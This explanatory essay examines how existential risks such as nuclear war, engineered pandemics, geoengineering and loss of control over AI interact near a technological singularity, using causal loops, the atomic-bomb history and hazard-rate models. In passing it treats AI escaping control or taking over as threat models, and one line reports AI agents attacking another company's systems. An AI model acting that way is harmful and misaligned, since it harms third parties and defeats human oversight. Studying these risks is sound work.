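# How existential risks interact near a technological singularity, and why their timing is hard to predict

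## What it means for existential risks to interact near a singularity

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Researchers mostly estimate these risks one at a time, partly because few people are experts in both, say, virology and missile defence. But all three risks depend on technology, and many writers expect AI to speed up technological progress, perhaps so sharply that people can no longer foresee or steer it. That hypothetical period is called a technological singularity. Near one, the risks might trigger or inhibit one another, or materialize at times that researchers could not predict by studying any single risk.

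Suppose the United States or China comes to believe that the other is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a crisis along these lines. States have gone to war before because they feared a rival's decisive advantage. Neither country would lightly bomb the data centres of a nuclear power, but a government might run some risk of nuclear war to avoid permanent inferiority, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan is an obvious flashpoint because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

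Rendall and colleagues give several decent reasons to doubt this chain. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. But governments act on what they fear, and even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make them quick to attack. The chain could therefore occur without superintelligence, as long as a government expects it soon.

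An analyst who estimates nuclear risk from the record since 1945 has no variable for AI progress. An analyst of AI risk asks whether AI systems will turn on people, and would classify this war as a nuclear risk. Both could do their jobs well without estimating the probability that matters here, that of nuclear war *given* an apparent AI breakthrough. They would also miss how each risk affects the other's timing. In this scenario, the nuclear danger peaks when one side seems to pull ahead in AI, so it comes earlier or later depending on how fast AI advances. A nuclear war over Taiwan would presumably wreck chip supplies and slow AI down, which would postpone the AI risk.

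### The basic terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is global and "terminal", meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A small nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's prospects.

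Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It includes vast worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover, and writers often set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The distinction matters for interaction because two catastrophes that humanity would survive separately might together destroy it. A list limited to risks that are existential by themselves omits such pairs.

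A hazard is what does the damage, such as a virus or a warhead. A vulnerability is whatever makes people or institutions easy to damage, such as a city having only three days of food. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) treats global catastrophe as the result of pairing the two. One disaster can therefore make another worse without adding any new hazard, simply by leaving people more vulnerable.

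Two risks are coupled when the state or occurrence of one changes the probability or timing of the other. Coupling can run in only one direction. For example, an asteroid strike could cause a famine, but not the reverse. In a feedback loop, a change has effects that come back to strengthen it (positive feedback) or weaken it (negative feedback). The Taiwan story as told above is a coupling. It would become a positive feedback loop if the crisis made both governments build military AI faster, which frightened both of them more, or a negative one if the fighting cut off the supply of chips.

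### Three meanings of "singularity"

People use the word in at least three senses, and arguments about timing go wrong when a writer slides between them.

One sense of "singularity" is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a superior one. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop could involve hardware as well as software, with AI improving both chips and the capacity to make them. They also report the main objection, that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

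In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and some growth equations reach one at a definite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must have stopped describing the world by that date.

The remaining sense of "singularity" is a limit to foresight. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The novelist Vernor Vinge later argued that people cannot picture what minds greater than their own would do. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point when they liken humans who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas who wonder how humans might beat them.

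One sense of "singularity" can easily apply without the others. An intelligence explosion could run for two years and then stall against a physical limit, without any quantity becoming infinite. Foresight could fail for political reasons while AI improved at a steady pace. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he also described it as part of one exponential curve. An exponential is finite on every date, so he cannot have meant the mathematical sense.

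Rapid technological progress affects how existential risks interact mostly by crowding them together in time. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. Dangerous inventions that would have come decades apart would then arrive within a few years of each other, and institutions would have to cope with the second before they had recovered from the first. If progress is slower, the same links between risks may exist but matter much less, because institutions would have time to deal with the risks one at a time.

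### Five forms of interaction

"Interaction" is itself a loose word. It covers at least five different causal arrangements:

- One event causes another. A coalition of hot countries starts to cool the planet artificially, Russia objects, and the dispute grows into a major war. (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, offer this example.)
- One event weakens defences against another. A pandemic kills the people who run the vaccine plants, and a second virus arrives a year later.
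- Two events are jointly necessary. An AI system with bad goals orders a dangerous virus, and a careless laboratory makes it; better behaviour by either one would have prevented the outbreak.
- Two risks share a driver. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) model technologies that grow cheaper and more capable each year, which puts synthetic viruses, unaligned AI and, to a lesser extent, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons within reach of more people at once.
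- One event prevents or pre-empts another. A well-designed superintelligence arrives early and helps people build defences against the weapons that would otherwise have killed them.

Different forms of interaction call for different remedies. If an AI crisis would lead to nuclear war, defusing the crisis removes both dangers. If two risks only share a driver, stopping one does not stop the other. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading and compound risks* gives AI as an example of a shared driver, because it may lower the barriers to both engineering bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks on infrastructure. Banning certain laboratory equipment would reduce the risk from bioweapons but not the risk from cyberattacks.

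A risk that causes extinction also pre-empts any later extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once. Two risks can therefore be statistically linked even though neither affects the other's causes.

Some interactions reduce the damage. Baum and colleagues point out that a nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, would bring less extreme temperatures if it struck an overheated planet. They also describe measures that protect against several risks, such as food stockpiles and isolated refuges. Other measures trade one risk for another. Nuclear power stations, for example, cut greenhouse gas emissions but may spread the means to make bombs.

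### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom (2002) mostly considered existential risks one by one. He described the usual way of combining them, which is to assign each specific disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. This works if the disasters are mutually exclusive and each probability already accounts for the effects of the other risks, but the second condition is hard to meet. The paper also describes interactions between risks. For example, if civilisation collapsed after people had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, the survivors might never recover, so depletion and collapse together could do permanent damage that neither would do alone.

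The same paper makes the best-known argument for pre-emption. Bostrom reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that developing it early would help with the other risks. For example, it would shorten the gap between inventing self-replicating nanomachines and deploying a defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Because the order of arrival matters, he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The argument depends heavily on the premise that the danger from AI is the same whenever it arrives. If more years of safety research would reduce that danger, developing superintelligence early would make it riskier, which the argument does not take into account.

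Alexey Turchin wrote a book-length treatment, *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008), and later drew a map of "double scenarios" that goes through the risks in pairs. So few people have tried this partly because there are so many pairs. Ten risks make 45 pairs, or 90 if order matters, and hardly any pair has a literature of its own.

Tonn and MacGregor (2009), in *A singular chain of events*, took the opposite approach and followed a single scenario to human extinction. The scenario has three blocks. First, some events severely reduce the human population within a few years. Then civilisation and its technology regress, and more people die. Finally, the environment changes on a global scale, the survivors are unprepared for it, and the last human dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000.

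A story like this shows that a path exists but gives little indication of how likely it is. Each added step makes a particular chain less probable. For example, five steps at 50 per cent each have a combined probability of about 3 per cent. But there are very many possible chains, and nobody has counted them. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, so the past is little help in estimating probabilities.

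By 2019, people in the effective altruism community had used the phrase "combination existential risks" and compared such risks to the way other species go extinct. Animal species commonly die out from several causes at once. Poaching and habitat loss both threaten the rhinoceros. The black-footed ferret lost both its habitat and its prey, the prairie dog, which hunting and plague had reduced. Once a population is small enough, it can keep shrinking on its own because mates become hard to find and chance losses matter more. The comparison is limited because humans aren't being hunted and can foresee threats and plan for them. Still, it suggests that a single cause that kills everybody may be unusual.

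### Geoengineering and collapse

The most carefully developed pair of interacting risks in this literature involves geoengineering rather than AI. Baum and colleagues consider a world that has failed to cut emissions and cools itself by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere (stratospheric aerosol injection). The particles fall out within about five years, so the spraying has to continue. If it stops, the hidden warming returns at about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate at the time of writing. People would therefore have a strong reason to continue, and probably would, unless a pandemic or nuclear war left them unable to. The survivors would then face rapid warming after already losing their fertiliser, fuel and climate scientists, and could not tell which crops would suit the next year's weather. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction in this scenario.

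They also wrote down what the decision looks like, in terms of expected value:

EV(SAI) = [EV(S) + EV(A) + EV(D)] − [EV(R) + EV(C)]

The first bracket covers the world with aerosol injection, where the injection succeeds (S), stops without any other disaster (A), or stops because of one (D). The second covers the world without it, where there is ordinary climate change (R) or climate change plus the same outside disaster (C). Each term is already weighted by its probability. An analysis of climate alone would drop D and C, the terms in which civilisation might end for good. Baum and colleagues assume that D is worse than C, but admit this is open to question, because a society spared decades of warming might be better able to cope with the pandemic.

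Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, think the danger is smaller than people had assumed. If a few powerful countries ran the programme by agreement and kept spare equipment, it should withstand all but the most extreme catastrophes. This partly agrees with Baum and colleagues, who had already written that neither the Second World War nor the First World War together with the 1918 influenza would have been enough to stop a broad coalition. That is reassuring for ordinary climate policy, but people who study extinction are worried about the extreme catastrophes that remain. Heat may also not be the only consequence. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* includes a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation among the possible effects of abruptly stopping solar radiation modification (SRM),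 the general name for such schemes.

### Three claims to keep apart

Writers who say that existential risks interact near a singularity often mean three things at once.

The weakest claim is that the risks interact, meaning that at least some of them are coupled strongly enough to matter. Plausible mechanisms are easy to find, as the examples above show, but their plausibility is poor evidence of how strong they are.

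Interaction between existential risks doesn't necessarily raise the total risk. If Bostrom was right about early superintelligence, one of the strongest interactions lowers it. The net effect depends on whether causing and weakening outweigh preventing and softening, and that balance could change from one decade to the next.

The most ambitious claim is that interaction makes the timing unpredictable. For this to be true, interaction must add uncertainty of its own, for instance through feedback so fast that small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting when things happen. A link between risks is not enough, because linked events can be predictable. The Moon's motion drives the tides, and harbour authorities publish tide tables years ahead. A link can even make timing easier to predict. If one disaster reliably followed another by six months, the first would help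 us date the second. It is also not enough to show that nobody can predict when a nuclear war will happen, because nobody could do that before AI was a factor.

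## Causal arguments: how technology lets one risk feed another

The argument that existential risks interact near a singularity rests mostly on proposed feedback loops, in which a change sets off a chain of effects that eventually acts on the original change. Four loops recur in the literature. An AI race, accelerating science and increasingly fragile institutions would each add to the danger, while warnings and accidents would limit it. A loop works only if every link in it holds, and informed people doubt at least one link in each.

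### The race for an AI advantage

The race loop starts with the same belief as the Taiwan crisis, that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as competent people. Rendall and colleagues point out that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A government that fears coming second therefore has a reason to skimp on safety work. Racing countries also keep secrets, which makes it harder for their researchers to solve safety problems together. And if several groups could build the technology, the least cautious one sets the risk for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. All of this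 makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI.

The race also makes war more likely. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of AI systems are imprecise, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a confrontation. Military AI also leaves leaders less time to decide. A state that is losing ground might even let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

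The fear of war then makes coming second look worse, so countries hurry more. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who would risk nuclear war to avoid defeat might also tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Each country's haste confirms the other's fears, which makes both hurry even more.

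In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state that can destroy a few of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. To escape that threat, the attacker would have to stop missiles, find any bombs already smuggled into the attacker's cities, and block every other means of delivery. Meanwhile, the defender would be looking for new means of delivery, and would have many options even without AGI. If Fearon is right, getting to AGI first brings no sudden leap in military power, so it gives other states no reason to panic or start a preventive war.

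This argument is fairly convincing about invasion, but it is a weaker objection to the loop, because unfounded fears can sustain it. Fearon also expects that any attempt to escape nuclear vulnerability would provoke a concerted effort to restore it, which would itself be an arms race. And nuclear deterrence between states offers little protection against an AI system that no state controls.

There is also doubt that an AI race would lead to preventive attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that the superpowers deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and because AI progress has no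 obvious threshold at which to attack. If that is right, war over AI is less likely, but the threat of war also won't slow the race, which could still end in loss of control over AI.

The weakest link seems to be the assumption that both sides are racing, which Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt. China, at least in public, is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Washington has loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in an all-out race. If only one country is racing, there is no feedback between them. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could be self-fulfilling if it persuades China to start racing.

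### A century of inventions in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the main argument for an acceleration loop in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). People can copy an AI system that does research far faster than they can train a scientist, so research effort could grow much faster than it ever has. Better AI also attracts investment, which pays for more chips and more AI. The results then affect biology, chemistry and weapons design.

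The history of nuclear weapons suggests how closely faster invention could crowd the risks together. Physicists took about six and a half years to get from discovering nuclear fission to testing the first atomic bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union took another 18 years to set up a hotline for nuclear crises. If invention had moved ten times faster, the bomb would have followed fission by about eight months. If diplomacy had still moved at its ordinary speed, the 18 years before the hotline would have brought as much invention as 180 years at the old rate.

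Some simple arithmetic shows how much the objection about procurement and production, which Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre both raise, could matter. Let *s* be the share of a project's time that AI cannot shorten, and let AI do the rest *a* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*a*)

If a fifth of a project's time goes on clinical trials, construction and permits, and AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about five times faster. To speed a project up tenfold, AI would have to shorten at least 90 per cent of the work, which is hard for anything that involves factories.

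Bottlenecks slow some things more than others. Someone who writes malicious software needs little besides a computer, whereas a country that wants to vaccinate its population needs trials, production lines and public cooperation. Bottlenecks could therefore delay some defences more than the attacks they are meant to stop. In other cases they help the defender, since a would-be bioterrorist still has to make a laboratory procedure work. The objection gives good reason to doubt that all technology will speed up tenfold, but much less reason to expect that the dangerous inventions will stay decades apart.

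The least certain link here is from faster AI research to faster science in general. AI companies have begun to measure how much their systems speed up the companies' own research, but software has few physical bottlenecks and may be a poor guide to biology. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts are limited evidence, because none of the experts had experienced such a transition.

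### Fragile systems

A society can become more vulnerable to every hazard at once without anyone inventing a new weapon. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) explains how by adding the concepts of amplification and latent risk to those of hazard and vulnerability. Amplification is the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. When food prices jump, for example, governments restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further. Latent risk lies dormant under present conditions and becomes active under others. A country that can no longer farm without computers has a latent risk that nobody notices while the computers work.

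Arnscheidt and colleagues think vulnerability has been growing because the world is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on advanced technology. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but when one does fall, they all fall. Trade similarly lets a region with a bad harvest buy food elsewhere, but it also lets a large enough shock reach everyone.

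Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, put the relation as a formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure here means how much contact the hazard has with whatever is vulnerable to it. Read literally, the formula implies that doubling a vulnerability doubles the risk from every hazard that exploits it. For example, if propaganda destroys trust in public authorities, people may ignore their advice in both a pandemic and a nuclear emergency. The formula is only a rough guide because it has no term for how one factor changes another, as happens in a feedback loop.

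Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, goes further and suggests that if technology keeps developing, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He starts with a system that needs all of its *N* components, where component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ. The chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

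If a system needs all its components, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system fails about 10 per cent of the time with ten components and 63 per cent of the time with a hundred. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, whose failure would affect many farms at once.

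Shared suppliers make matters worse because people often don't know they have them. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory.

Manheim argues that moderate spending on reliability can make the eventual failure larger. Suppose a company spends enough that its service rarely fails. Other companies then build on it, discard their older equipment and lose the workers who knew how to use it. When the service does fail, it disrupts much more than it would have earlier. Each company also spends less on safety than would be best for society, because the most it can lose is its own business, while its failure hurts many others.

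The hypothesis depends on several assumptions, and Manheim acknowledges that any of them could be false. It assumes that at least one critical system will keep trading resilience for efficiency, that economic growth will not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap, and that engineers will remain unable to foresee some failures. Computer networks are already a partial counterexample, since engineers designed them to survive faults. Manheim answers that this protects them only against the faults that engineers expected.

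Kasirzadeh (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms wear down institutions until some event causes a collapse. In her illustrative scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have ruined public debate, and household devices have many security flaws. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments struggle to cooperate because nobody trusts anyone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

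Most steps in this scenario are individually believable, but the last one, from worldwide disorder to permanent collapse, has very little support. Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but because economies recovered, it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that a collapse could become irreversible if the survivors were too few and scattered to cooperate effectively, which may happen at a much larger population than the minimum needed for genetic viability. They still call complete extinction a high bar.

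Another objection to the accumulative view is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict what they add up to. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity reflects reality and calls for better monitoring. This gives more reason to study the hypothesis than to accept it. Until someone identifies a threshold and a way to measure how close society is to it, an observer could interpret almost any bad decade as evidence of accumulation.

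### Warnings and restraint

An accident or near miss can also reduce danger by alarming the public and leading governments to impose controls or developers to slow down. Shovelain and Turchin include a version of this negative feedback in their model, where some catastrophes limit themselves by damaging the technology behind them. In a small example from August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training after its agents attacked another company's systems.

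The standard historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, notes that the superpowers set up a nuclear hotline only after the crisis showed how easily they could miscalculate. The United States also told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to have an accident. Rendall and colleagues expect that countries could share AI safety methods for the same reason.

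Restraint on AI has one practical advantage. The most capable systems currently need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them, so inspectors could in principle find out who has how many. Brundage admits that inspections alone would not reveal what the chips are used for. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware eventually, so this kind of control may not last.

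Capable AI might reduce other risks. It could help monitor arms control agreements, and leaders who used it well might misjudge their rivals less often. But a measure that reduces one risk may increase another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could help police catch someone engineering a pandemic but would also help a dictator find dissidents. It might also reveal the location of nuclear forces that a country thought were safe from attack, which would weaken deterrence. Whether the technology lowers total risk depends on which of these effects is largest, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate this.

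Restraint fails most easily by coming too late. People need a warning that is frightening enough to prompt action but mild enough to survive, and then they need time to act. Arms control agreements with inspections took years to negotiate, while Brundage thinks decisions at AI companies already shift the competitive balance within weeks or months.

A long period without disaster can weaken caution. Rendall and colleagues say that the absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever. They fear that early success in controlling AI would lead to the same complacency, in which case a run of good luck would increase the danger.

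### The atomic bomb as a test case

The history of the atomic bomb contains parts of all four loops. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of useful power from the atom as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and within days thought of a nuclear chain reaction, though he did not know which element would sustain one. Niels Bohr wrote in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the release of nuclear energy seemed.

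In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. Opinion changed gradually. Enrico Fermi at first called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Bohr thought that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take the industrial effort of a whole country. He was nearly right, but the scale of the work did not prevent it from being done.

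Szilard tried to start a restraint loop early in 1939 by asking physicists not to publish their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the effort failed. That August Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942.

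By then the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Americans did not know this. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on grounds of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Fear of a German bomb had therefore driven the Americans to race a rival that was making little effort to build one, and they kept going after that fear no longer applied. American worries about China are uncomfortably similar, although the similarity does not prove that those worries are mistaken.

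In 1942, some of the physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they stopped to do the calculations, which showed that it would not. This counts against the race argument, because haste did not crowd out safety work in that case. It helped that the danger was obvious and that a few people could check it with pen and paper, which may not be true of a misaligned AI system.

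The bomb then became a risk to everyone. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The arsenals also carried a risk that went unrecognized for decades. Governments were already using them to deter each other long before scientists worked out, in the early 1980s, that their worst effect could be a nuclear winter.

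The case is good evidence that fear of one danger can create another, but weaker evidence that interaction makes timing unpredictable. An analyst in 1935 could not have predicted when nuclear war would become a risk, mainly because nobody had discovered fission, and that discovery did not depend on an arms race. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Kasirzadeh quotes, attributes nuclear weapons to an "unpredictable scientific breakthrough". After the breakthrough, the race may have made the date of the first bomb easier to predict, since a government that spends whatever it takes is likely to finish sooner and within a narrower range of dates than scattered university laboratories would.

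It is also unclear how much the fear of Germany sped up the building of the atomic bomb, even though historians know the dates, the letters and the budgets. Physicists in several countries knew about fission by early 1939, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. The fear may have brought it forward by five years, or by twenty.

### Strength and speed

Even a precedent for a causal path, such as the bomb, doesn't tell us how strong the links are. Suppose a scare about a rival's AI leads to a response that causes another scare, and each scare is four-fifths as large as the one before. The scares die out, and together they add up to five times the original. If the actors and motives are the same but each scare is a fifth larger than the one before, the tenth repetition is about six times the size of the original, and nothing in the loop stops the growth.

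Speed makes a similar difference. Ten year-long rounds would give governments a decade to notice the pattern and negotiate, whereas ten monthly rounds would be over before most legislatures had held a hearing. In practice, the race, acceleration and fragility loops would run alongside the restraint loop, and the outcome would depend on which was faster. Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that their framework is not a complete causal model and that it works least well when hazards trigger one another or develop slowly, which are the cases that matter most here.

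## Probability models: what coupling does to the total risk and its timing

To work out how much a coupling adds to the total risk, researchers first need a way to combine risks that exist at the same time. Actuaries and engineers do this with hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and no such war has happened yet, there is about a 1 per cent chance that one will start in the next year.

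### Adding hazard rates

Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard rate at time *t*. The probability of reaching time *t* without the event is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*)

The integral adds up the hazard between the start and time *t*, and the exponential converts this total into the probability that no catastrophe has occurred by then. At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the total after 50 years is 0.5, so that probability is about 61 per cent.

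If several risks are independent, their hazard rates simply add up:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [*h*₁(*u*) + *h*₂(*u*) + … + *h*ₙ(*u*)] d*u*)

For example, hazard rates of 0.1 per cent a year for pandemics, 0.2 per cent for nuclear war and 0.3 per cent for AI add up to 0.6 per cent a year, which gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years.

This sum treats the AI hazard as the same whether or not there has been a war. To couple the two, let the AI hazard be *a* before a war and *b* afterwards, and let *w* be the hazard rate of a war that humanity would survive. The chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe until time *t* is then

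*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*w*+*a*)*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ *w* e^(−(*w*+*a*)*u*) e^(−*b*(*t*−*u*)) d*u*

The first term covers futures with neither a war nor an AI catastrophe. The second covers futures where war breaks out at some time *u*, after which the AI hazard is *b* instead of *a*.

Suppose war has a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year and triples the annual AI hazard from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years is then 13.1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if war were impossible. If war instead wrecked the chip industry and cut the annual AI hazard to 0.05 per cent, the chance would fall to 8.0 per cent. The same equation therefore applies whether war raises or lowers the AI risk.

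Coupling also changes the timing of the risk. In the version where war triples the hazard, the average AI hazard among surviving futures rises from 0.2 per cent a year at the start to about 0.35 per cent in year 50, because a growing share of those futures have had a war. An analyst who ignored wars would see only this slow rise, but one who followed the news would know the day the hazard tripled, and so could better predict the timing of AI risk because of the coupling.

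### Correlation and causation

People often assume that correlated risks must be more dangerous in total than independent ones. For existential risks, the opposite is true if the probability of each risk stays the same. The chance that at least one of two events happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Two independent risks of 10 per cent each give a total risk of 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that both happen or neither does, the total is only 10 per cent. Positive correlation makes the disasters more likely to happen together, which raises the chance that neither happens.

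A shared driver has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose there is an even chance that countries race to develop new technology. If they race, AI and engineered pathogens each carry a 20 per cent risk. If they don't, neither carries any risk. Each risk is still 10 per cent overall, but the total is 18 per cent, slightly below the 19 per cent for independent risks.

The lower total means less existential risk only if either disaster alone would be existential. The shared driver also doubles the chance that both happen, from 1 to 2 per cent, so it would double the existential risk if humanity could survive either disaster but not both. Perfect correlation would make that risk ten times as high as with independent disasters.

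Causal amplification works differently because it changes the probability of one of the risks. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a war that humanity would survive, and that the war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 15 per cent. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

The link between war and AI has added two percentage points.

Those two points are easy to count twice. A forecaster who puts AI risk at 7 per cent may already have allowed for the possibility of war, and adding more for interaction would then be a mistake. But an estimate of 5 per cent that assumes peace is too low. Saying that interaction raises the total therefore means that the total is higher than it would be if the risks were not linked, and not that every published estimate needs an upward correction.

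### Existential risk factors

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, even if it could not cause one directly. A security factor lowers that probability. Ord measures a risk factor by how much lower the total risk would be if the factor did not exist. By this measure, the war in the example above contributes two percentage points.

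In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guesses that eliminating the possibility of war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in 60, which is far more than the risk from asteroids. He estimates that climate change poses a existential risk of about 0.1 per cent directly, and between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor, meaning through its effect on other risks.

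The contributions of individual factors don't have to add up to the total risk, because the same added risk can depend on several factors. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening, rising to 15 per cent if there is both a war and a collapse of public trust. If both are otherwise certain to happen, preventing either one lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and preventing both lowers it by the same amount.

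Comparing everything by its effect on total risk also assumes that existential catastrophes are about equally bad. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explicitly assumes that the risks differ in probability but not in severity.

If the chances of surviving two independent risks are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the chance of surviving both is *s*₁*s*₂, so each percentage point added to *s*₁ raises the chance of surviving both by only *s*₂ points. When one risk is 90 per cent, eliminating another risk of 10 per cent raises the chance of survival only from 9 to 10 per cent. The philosopher Adam Elga gives a milder example, in which people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving one risk and an intervention against it is worth about 24 per cent more than one against the other. He agrees that the difference is modest when survival is above 90 per cent, and credits Ord with noting that it nearly disappears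 when all the risks are close to zero.

Ord doubts that "double catastrophes" add much to the total risk. If two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. Even if one disaster makes the other more likely, the total risk may rise only slightly. Ord considers a one in 20 chance that climate change becomes extreme enough to multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten. He puts that pandemic risk at about one in 10,000 per century, so the average would rise to only 1.45 in 10,000. By contrast, a stress that raised AI risk from 10 to 11 per cent would add over 200 times as much.

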